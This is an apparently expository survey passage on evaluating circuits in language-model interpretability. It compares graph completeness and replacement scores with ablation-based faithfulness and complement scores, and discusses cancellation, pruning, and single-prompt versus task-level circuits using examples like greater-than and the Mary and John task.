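*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a graph completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoders explain only 70% to 80% of the variance, so a graph can score high even when the reconstruction error is fairly large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses "completeness" to mean the complement score, so a value of 0.95 there would be a very bad result.

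### The scores after pruning

Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors, so both scores can also measure what is lost by pruning. They give these figures for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
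| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers its score by 0.04. Cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers the score by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. Figures like these help in choosing a threshold, but they don't show whether the 27 nodes, or even the 236, would make the model write "SG".

The result also depends on how pruned nodes become errors. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint replication by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When they prune a feature, they add its contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. Pruned features that push a target in opposite directions can therefore cancel inside the error node, which makes the missing part look smaller than if each feature were counted separately.

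Birardi and Paulo compute the replacement score differently for graphs in which they have merged features into labelled groups. They count only the influence that passes through grouped features, so a good feature that isn't in a group lowers the score, just as an error would.

### Positive and negative edges

Influence uses absolute values, so it can't show whether the edges in a pruned graph add up to the right output. Suppose three features feed a logit directly, with edge weights of +2, +3 and −3. The logit is 2, and ablating everything brings it to 0. The next table shows the effect of keeping only some of the edges. It covers both absolute values and an alternative that Ameisen and colleagues mention, setting negative weights to 0.

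| Edges kept | Influence kept, absolute values | Influence kept, negatives set to 0 | Logit | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 25% | 40% | 2 | 1.0 |
| +2 and +3 | 62.5% | 100% | 5 | 2.5 |
| +2 and −3 | 62.5% | 40% | −1 | −0.5 |
| +3 and −3 | 75% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 100% | 100% | 2 | 1.0 |

Keeping only the +2 edge retains 25% of the influence and recovers the logit exactly. Adding the +3 edge raises the influence to 62.5% but makes the logit 2.5 times its correct value, a faithfulness score of 2.5. Keeping +2 and −3 retains the same influence but has a faithfulness score of −0.5. The circuit with +3 and −3 has the most influence of any that omits an edge, but it recovers none of the logit. Setting negative weights to 0 doesn't help, because the circuit with +2 and +3 then scores 100% on influence even though it overshoots the logit.

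The low influence score in the first row correctly reflects that the circuit leaves out most of what fed the logit, even though the circuit passes every ablation test. The circuit contains only the +2 edge. Its complement score is 0, and it satisfies subset completeness because that criterion only removes parts of the circuit itself. But the model also computed two larger contributions that happened to cancel. If the feature behind the −3 edge were off on a similar prompt, the logit would be 5, and nothing in the circuit would explain why.

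Real models can have much more cancellation than this. *Through the Looking Glass* counts the neurons and attention channels needed to account for 90% of the direct contributions to a predicted token, in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. The median was 53 components when contributions kept their signs and the target was 90% of their net sum. With absolute values, the median was 23,971, more than half of the model's 46,080. At the median, the contributions against the token added up to about 20 times the net sum.

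The same paper tested the two rankings by removing components. It divided the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all other logits. Removing the top 64 components gave a ratio of 5.5 with the signed ranking and 3.2 with the absolute one. The absolute ranking includes components with large negative contributions, and removing those can raise the token's logit.

These numbers don't apply directly to attribution graphs. Transcoder features are sparse, with far fewer active on each token, so they may cancel less. Influence also includes indirect paths, while these rankings use only direct contributions. The amount of cancellation in a typical attribution graph would be easy to measure, because edge weights are signed until step 1 of the pruning algorithm removes the signs.

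### Scores from one run, ablations from another

A feature's influence is its share of a computation the model has already run. After an ablation, the model runs a new computation, in which the remaining features may no longer have the activations used to calculate their influence.

In Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, each feature outputs 0 if its total input is below a threshold, and outputs that total unchanged if it is above. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 3.5 and inputs of 3, 1 and 1, so its activation is 5. A graph that keeps only the strongest input retains 60% of the total, but the feature's activation falls to 0 because 3 is below the threshold. Keeping one more input raises the share by only 20 percentage points, to 80%, but raises the activation from 0 to 4.

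*Through the Looking Glass* tested how much this matters. Keeping only the eight components with the largest direct contributions at the final position, and setting all others there to zero, reproduced the model's token in only 7% of cases. A search that put back the components supplying the kept ones found sets that did reproduce it, with a median size of eight. The search stopped once a set gave the model's answer, so it shows that small sufficient circuits exist, but not that they can be predicted in advance. Components with large contributions are of little use in a circuit without the smaller ones that activate them. Influence should do better than direct contributions here because it counts those earlier components, but it weights them in proportion to their share of the input, whatever the threshold.

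Removing components also had less effect than the sum of their contributions. In the paper's tests, removing the top 4, 16 or 64 components lowered the token's logit by only 42% to 50% of that sum. The remaining components partly compensated, as the backup heads do in the Mary and John circuit. Influence includes the full contribution of such components, although the model can partly replace them.

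Redundancy can also leave important features with no influence. The OR component in Chen and colleagues' toy transformer computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the number of its two inputs that are running. We can think of it as a feature with an activation of ReLU(1 − x), which subtracts from a constant output of 1. When both inputs run, x is 2 and the feature is off, so it doesn't appear in the graph. Neither input has a path to the output through it, and both have an influence of 0. Ablating both inputs switches the feature on and lowers the output to 0, yet a graph without the inputs could have perfect scores, because the constant isn't an error node.

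Error nodes cause another kind of disagreement, because they always lower the graph scores but an experimenter can leave them running in an ablation test. In the earlier example, doing so raised the faithfulness score from 0.40 to 0.80. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where this would be seriously misleading. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the input to the refusal features could not be traced. The poor graph score is a better guide here than a sufficiency test that keeps those error nodes, because the graph would probably pass that test by reproducing the refusal, without explaining how the model recognised the request.

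Finally, when the graph traces a single logit, the last normalisation affects the comparison because it responds to an ablation by rescaling all the logits together. When *Through the Looking Glass* used raw logits in GPT-2, this made the measured effect of a removal negative relative to the predicted effect. Comparing the token's logit with that of its strongest competitor largely avoids this problem, which is another reason to trace and test the same logit difference.

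### How well influence predicts ablation

Influence still helps predict the effects of ablations. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the model's output with and without the feature. On a log-log scale, this divergence correlated most strongly with the feature's influence on the logits, less with the weight of its direct edge to the logit, and least with its activation. Counting indirect paths therefore predicts ablation effects better than using direct effects alone.

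For each pair of features, they then compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one with the relative change in the later feature's activation when they ablated the earlier one. The average rank correlation was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect.

These are good results for a number that takes no interventions to compute, and they support using influence to decide which features to look at first. They are weaker evidence that influence can decide which features to keep together as a circuit, for several reasons:

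- Both experiments ablated one feature at a time, so they couldn't reveal most interactions. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, most single ablations had no effect at all, while removing many features together clearly did.
- The comparisons were between magnitudes. A feature that lowers the logit by 3 counts the same as one that raises it by 3, so a perfect correlation would be compatible with every row of the table on cancellation. Mazur and colleagues, who compared influence with ablation effects for 870 ordered pairs of features per graph, also took absolute values on both sides.
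- Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching, so some of the agreement on direct effects is close to automatic. For the pairs of features, they clamped the MLP outputs from the ablated feature's layer to two layers later, a range they call arbitrary.

Influence can also rank thousands of features correctly and still produce a bad circuit, because omitting a few features with large effects of the same sign can make the circuit's total effect wrong.

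### A better replacement model with a lower score

Lindsey and colleagues found a direct conflict between the two kinds of measurement. They had trained transcoders for GPT-2 to reconstruct each MLP layer separately and wanted them to work better together. So they put them all into the model at once, without error nodes, and continued training them to reduce both reconstruction error and the KL divergence from the original model's output.

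| | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of the replacement model | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance, average over layers | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The method brought the replacement model's output much closer to the original model's, but the replacement score fell slightly. Lindsey and colleagues had chosen that score to measure how much computation the transcoders capture, so they didn't pursue the method. It would have looked like a success in a test that runs the features without error nodes.

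The disagreement probably arises because the transcoders receive different inputs in the two measurements. In the replacement model, each transcoder receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier ones, whereas in an attribution graph it receives the original model's activations. Later transcoders may have learned during finetuning to compensate for earlier errors, which would improve the final output without shrinking the error nodes. The nearly constant unexplained variance is consistent with this. If so, the lower KL divergence is a real gain in sufficiency, but part of it may come from corrections that the original model doesn't need.

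The evidence is limited to one set of transcoders in a small model, and a drop of 0.018 is too small to show that finetuning harms the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a different balance between the two training goals might work better. The experiment does show that a large improvement in behaviour needn't raise the score.

The graph score can also reveal a problem that a measure of accuracy does not. The transcoders in this experiment were skip transcoders, which have an extra linear connection from input to output. In GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than ordinary per-layer transcoders at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were no better overall. Lindsey and colleagues explain that everything the linear connection passes on counts toward reconstruction accuracy, including the errors of earlier layers, but only what came from earlier features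 counts toward the replacement score. A transcoder can therefore reconstruct an MLP output accurately even when that output can't be traced back to the prompt.

Reconstruction error and replacement score usually improve together within one type of transcoder, so researchers train on reconstruction error and report the replacement score. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly, but training became unstable and noisy. Ameisen and colleagues also advise against optimising the graph scores. They used the scores to track improvements in their transcoders and to flag prompts that the method handled badly, and the scores suit both purposes well.

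### Why Ameisen and colleagues did not run the tests

Ameisen and colleagues give different reasons for not testing sufficiency and not relying on necessity.

They didn't test sufficiency because their hand-drawn diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary features. Such a diagram would probably fail the test, and they would learn nothing new from the failure. They leave it to future work to find a principled way to separate the interesting parts and measure what is lost. One possibility they mention is to compare related prompts and set aside the features that are active on all of them.

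They regard necessity as related to their own goal of mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the model really uses the mechanisms in the graph. But they find necessity too restrictive, because several mechanisms often work in parallel, and a mechanism can be important even if the model would manage without it. For example, in the graph for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, Lindsey and colleagues describe one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and shortcut paths straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". If the shortcuts were enough on their own, the "Texas" features would fail a necessity test, although they are part of how the model reached its answer.

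Their experiments suggest that single groups of features would often fail such a test. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the model's prediction, so they had to use negative multiples of the features' normal values. In the "DAG" example, reversing the group that promotes an "A" in the second position had only a minor effect on the logit, and they had to multiply its activation by −5 to get a clear effect. They note that this group has only one feature and acts on the logit indirectly. More generally, they suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

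Hanna and colleagues also did more than ablate features when they repeated the Dallas experiment with *circuit-tracer*. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times the value they had on a prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.30. This is good evidence that the features represent the state, but it doesn't show what would happen if the "Texas" features were simply removed.

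### The case for testing anyway

The argument about boring features doesn't apply to the pruned graph. Pruning keeps a "maths problem" feature if it has a lot of influence, so a pruned graph that fails without such a feature has a real gap.

Even the diagrams are testable if the baseline leaves the boring features nearly unchanged, as the counterfactual baseline did for the "maths problem" feature in the earlier example. The experimenter could also find the features that a family of prompts shares, as Ameisen and colleagues suggest, and keep them active in every condition, including the fully ablated one. The score would then measure whether the interesting features are sufficient given the shared ones, which is close to what the diagrams are meant to convey.

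The objection to necessity is right about pass-or-fail tests, because a mechanism may be real without being necessary. But a high complement score still shows that the graph omits another route to the behaviour. In the Dallas example, an experimenter could ablate the "Texas" path alone and then both paths to measure how much the shortcuts contribute, without having to call the first result a failure.

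No one yet knows how a graph completeness score of 0.70 translates into behaviour, and only experiments can show this. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training transcoders with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. They base this on the replacement score, and nobody has shown that the same ratio gives the most sufficient circuits. Running the four pruned graphs for the "SG" prompt as circuits would take only a few forward passes per baseline.

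The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes between showing that an interpretable model can substitute for a computation and showing that it works by the same mechanism, which takes further tests. Neither graph score establishes even substitution, because both come from a graph whose error nodes guarantee the right output. An ablation test without error nodes can establish substitution for the prompts it covers, but it can't establish the mechanism alone, as the circuit with only the +2 edge shows.

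The next table shows all four metrics for two of the circuits from the cancellation example. The values hold if the features get all their input from tokens and each pruned feature counts as a separate error.

| Metric | Question it answers | Only +2 kept | +3 and −3 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph completeness score | How much of the direct input to influential nodes does the graph account for? | 0.40 | 0.86 |
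| Replacement score | How much of the path strength can we trace back to the prompt? | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness score | Does the circuit produce the behaviour alone? | 1.0 | 0 |
| Complement score | How much of the behaviour is left without the circuit? | 0 | 1.0 |

One circuit has better graph scores and the other has better ablation scores, though both sets of scores were calculated correctly. The graph scores are relevant for deciding whether a set of transcoders is good enough to trace a prompt, or how much of the computation remains unexplained. A claim that the features in a pruned graph produced the model's answer needs support from the ablation scores, even if the graph score is high.

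## One prompt or a whole task

Patching experiments usually support a claim about a whole task. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found are meant to explain how GPT-2 small picks the name in any sentence like the one about Mary and John, and their scores are averages over many prompts. The claim an attribution graph supports is about only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare the graph to an execution trace. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

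A task circuit has to be sufficient and necessary across the task's prompts, including prompts that researchers didn't use to find it, while an attribution graph has to be sufficient and necessary only for the model's answer on its one prompt.

### Stored answers

Suppose a model uses ten features to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Each feature is active for one decade of start years and raises the logits of later years by 4 relative to those of earlier years. Nothing else affects that difference. The table gives the scores on this prompt and across all ten decades.

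| Circuit | Faithfulness score, one prompt | Complement score, one prompt | Faithfulness score, task | Complement score, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature for 1710–1719 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| All ten features | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first circuit passes both tests on its prompt because it stores the answer for that decade. If the model really works this way, the graph correctly describes how it handles the prompt, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model compares numbers. Testing across the whole task shows that the circuit stores only one answer. Such testing still can't distinguish all ten stored answers from one feature that compares the two years, since both would score 1 and 0.

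The stored answers may also come from the transcoder rather than the model. Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition contain "lookup table" features for particular combinations of inputs. Transcoders are trained to find sparse features that preserve information, but not to preserve the geometry. A transcoder could therefore split one general mechanism into many narrow features and still give the right output on every prompt.

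### The greater-than task

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used patching to study the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. They measured the total probability the model gave to two-digit years after the start year, minus the total for the other years. This difference averaged 81.7% across 10,000 prompts.

The circuit was found by patching in values from prompts whose start year ended in 01. A component that normally promotes years after 32 then promotes years after 01, many of which are wrong. The circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLPs. The heads bring the start year to the final position, and the MLPs raise the probability of later years.

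When only the circuit's paths carried normal values, the probability difference was 72.7%, which Hanna and colleagues report as 89.5% of the full model's. When the circuit received the 01 values and everything else ran normally, the difference fell to −36.6%. They divide by the full model's result without subtracting a fully ablated model's, so these results are not quite the faithfulness and complement scores. The difference was probably negative because of the choice of baseline, since the circuit was still running and promoting years after 01.

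They also ran the circuit on other kinds of prompt. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance when the event "started in" one year and "ended in" another, and 88.9% when the numbers were prices. On a bare list of years it recovered 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% after they added one MLP and two heads. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which compares 12 tasks in GPT-2 small, likewise groups the year and price versions together.

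GPT-2 small also wrongly uses the same circuit when a prompt gives the year an event ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, so it still predicts a later year. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that the MLPs could contain a lookup table of memorised later years. They think the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic.

The interpretability company Goodfire returned to the task in 2025 with a cross-layer transcoder. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a graph for the single prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Goodfire selected the features with the strongest edges to the top ten output tokens. It then ran about 100 prompts with different start years and calculated which output years each feature promoted directly. The features were a mixed set:

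- One is active only for start years from 06 to 14. It promotes years from about 10 to 30 and suppresses later ones.
- One affects the output only when the start year is 11, and promotes years close to 11.
- The feature with the strongest edge to "18" promotes late years, especially after 60, almost regardless of the start year.
- One promotes early years, which is the wrong direction for the task.
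- A parity feature promotes even years after odd start years. In ordinary text, it is active just before the second half of a contrast, such as "pros and cons".

The parity feature had the sixth-strongest effect on "20" out of 146 features, so it belongs in an explanation of why the model gave "20" a high logit. It has little to do with why later years score higher than earlier ones. Its effects on odd and even years would largely cancel in a test that sums the probabilities of all later years.

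The narrow features would also look different in a necessity test on one prompt than in a test on the whole task. The task has 97 possible start years, so a feature active for nine of them can affect only about 9% of the prompts. Removing it could ruin the answer for 1711 but hardly change the task average.

| Criterion | Hanna and colleagues' circuit | Goodfire's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 89.5% of the model's probability difference | not tested |
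| Necessity | probability difference fell to −36.6% | not tested |
| Subset completeness | not tested | not tested |
| Minimality | failed a later test by Shi and colleagues | not tested |
| Other start years | included in the main tests | activations and direct effects only |
| Other kinds of prompt | 67.8% to 98.8% recovered | not tested |

Goodfire reports no ablations, so the graph is a set of hypotheses about one prompt. Goodfire suggests that combining scores over several prompts might remove distracting features and give a cleaner circuit. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably results from training transcoders to be sparse. But Hanna and colleagues found that no single neuron in one of the main MLPs computes greater-than, while the ten most important together roughly do. Some of the fragmentation may therefore come from GPT-2 itself.

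### Worst cases within a task

A circuit that scores well on average over a task can still fail on particular prompts. To find such failures in the Mary and John, docstring and greater-than circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, paired each of 1,000 normal prompts per task with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts. For each of the million pairs per task, they replaced the values on all edges outside the circuit with values from the corrupted prompt and measured the KL divergence from the full model's output. They then examined the pairs with the highest divergence.

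They call this adversarial, but it involves no optimised or strange inputs. In a second experiment, they made the test easier by matching the prompts as the original datasets do. For example, the corrupted version of a Mary and John prompt kept the same place and object.

| Circuit | Matched: mean KL | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: worst | Mixed: mean KL | Mixed: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
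| Mary and John | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

For scale, if the model assigns a token a probability of 100% and the circuit assigns it 1%, the KL divergence is 4.6.

One of the worst matched prompts is about Stephen and Jacob and ends "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob", with at least 800 times the probability of "Stephen". The circuit repeated the subject in this way in all ten of the worst matched cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list. In three of the ten, the corrupted prompt happened to contain the same wrong name, so the replacement values may have pushed the circuit towards it, but that doesn't explain the other seven.

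The object in the sentence also mattered. Seven of those ten prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, although these are only two of the dataset's eight objects. The researchers suggest that components outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts, but didn't identify any. The object has no role in Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit, so this pattern points to a gap in that account.

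The docstring failures depended more on the replacement values. In seven of the ten worst mixed pairs, the corrupted prompt was the same function definition, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the word didn't appear in the normal prompt. With matched prompts, it usually predicted a real parameter of the function, but one the documentation had already described.

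The greater-than circuit did much better. Its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst mixed cases. Most of these cases combined a late start year, such as 1694, with a corrupted year ending in 01, so the replacement values favoured many years that the prompt ruled out. This result is compatible with the circuit's failure in Shi and colleagues' equivalence test, because a circuit that is slightly but consistently worse than the model fails that test even if it stays close to the model on every prompt.

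Sampling can bound a percentile, but it can't establish the true worst case. With 1,282 independent samples, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, but an experimenter can still vary the corrupted prompt and report the worst result.

### When different prompts give different circuits

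*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from June 2026, tested whether a model uses two mechanisms when two sets of prompts produce different circuits. In its copying task, the model receives a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and has to predict D. The tokens can be common or rare, but the rule stays the same.

The paper used ACDC to extract circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It ran three extractions per model in each of five conditions (four bands of token frequency and a control that mixed them), which gave 75 circuits. Every circuit was more accurate than each of 100 random sets with the same number of edges. This test is easy to pass, since random edges rarely form a working path from the prompt to the output. Removing the circuit is a more demanding test, and it reduced accuracy to 0% for 69 circuits and to at most 0.44%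 for the other six.

The circuits differed between bands, and in the four larger models those for rare tokens had more edges. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined edges, compared with 39% for two circuits from the same band, so most of the variation came from repeating the extraction.

To check whether the remaining differences mattered, the paper added the edges found in only one band to the edges common to all five conditions. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band, whereas edges specialized for rare tokens should mainly help with rare tokens. The paper concludes that structural differences between circuits are not enough to establish different mechanisms.

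A control experiment supports the method. Small transformers learned two rules, copying a token from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer, with a cue determining which one applied. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the transformers used different components for the two rules. The method then found circuits for the two rules with little overlap, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

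The circuits were not fully interchangeable, however. In the largest model, circuits from rarer tokens reached 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits from more common tokens reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this gap to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. It didn't test features inside components, so its conclusion may not extend to attribution graphs.

It can also be a mistake to treat one circuit as one mechanism, because a circuit can contain several. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, combined addition prompts with prompts that ask which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit from the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all its edges were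 also in at least one of the separate circuits, so it had apparently combined two mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task. The circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction in 86 and in neither in seven. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for finding the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. A good score on a whole task therefore doesn't imply that the model handles every prompt in the task the same way.

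The same components can do different things on different prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced what makes attention heads attend where they do on single prompts. In GPT-2 small, their circuits for Mary and John prompts formed clusters that depended heavily on the order of the names, and heads received different signals in different clusters. Comparing lists of heads would miss this difference.

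### Testing a graph across prompts

To test a graph on a held-out prompt, an experimenter can keep the graph's features, let their activations respond to the new prompt and ablate everything else. The new prompt's token positions need to match the original's. The experimenter also has to recompute the error nodes or leave them out because, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, error nodes are specific to one input.

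The most useful result for the 1711 graph would be a plot of the faithfulness score against the start year. If the score stayed high, the selected features would support the comparison across the whole range. If it peaked around 11, they would be specific to nearby years. A peak wouldn't refute the graph's account of 1711. It also wouldn't prove that GPT-2 stores its answers, since the transcoder may have split up a general mechanism.

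**Unions.** Suppose the graph for each of the 97 start years has 20 features that appear in every graph and 40 that appear in no other. The union of these graphs has 20 + 97 × 40 = 3,900 features. The union may well pass on the prompts that supplied its features, so a fair test needs new prompts and random feature sets of the same size for comparison. Tracking the union's size as prompts are added also shows how much they share features. The size levels off if new prompts reuse old features and keeps growing if each prompt adds its own. A union that passes may still be a mixture of mechanisms, like the circuit for addition and boxes.

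**Intersections.** In the same example, only 20 features are common to all the graphs. If these were sufficient on new prompts, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism. But a strict intersection can easily be too small. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the edges common to all five conditions retained 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, depending on the model. Keeping edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in all but the smallest model.

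This majority rule may work less well for features. A feature active for nine of 97 start years would never reach a majority, however important it is for those nine. And features common to many graphs may contribute little to the answer, as Li and Subramani found for the Mary and John task. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs for concepts such as toxicity, using 100 prompts per concept, and found that the features most predictive of the concept recurred 6 to 21 times as often as random ones. That suggests a shared core, but recurrence alone doesn't show that the core is sufficient.

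**Contrastive pairs.** An experimenter can run the prompt for 1745 but give the graph's features their values from 1711. If those features are sufficient to carry the start year, 20 and 30 should become possible answers. If the features are necessary, running 1711 with their values from 1745 should remove those answers. As with any counterfactual baseline, the test covers only what differs between the prompts. A pair such as 1711 and 1712 therefore tests little more than whether 12 is a valid answer, while 1711 and 1789 test most of the range. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses related prompts to help label features, but labelling them doesn't test the circuit.

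It would help to know which prompts belong together before merging any graphs. Rai and colleagues group prompts by the attribution scores of their edges, then find a circuit for each group. Attribution graphs could similarly be merged within each group and tested on the other groups. If each group's merged graph also works on the other groups' prompts, the groups probably differ in the features selected, not in how the model does the task.
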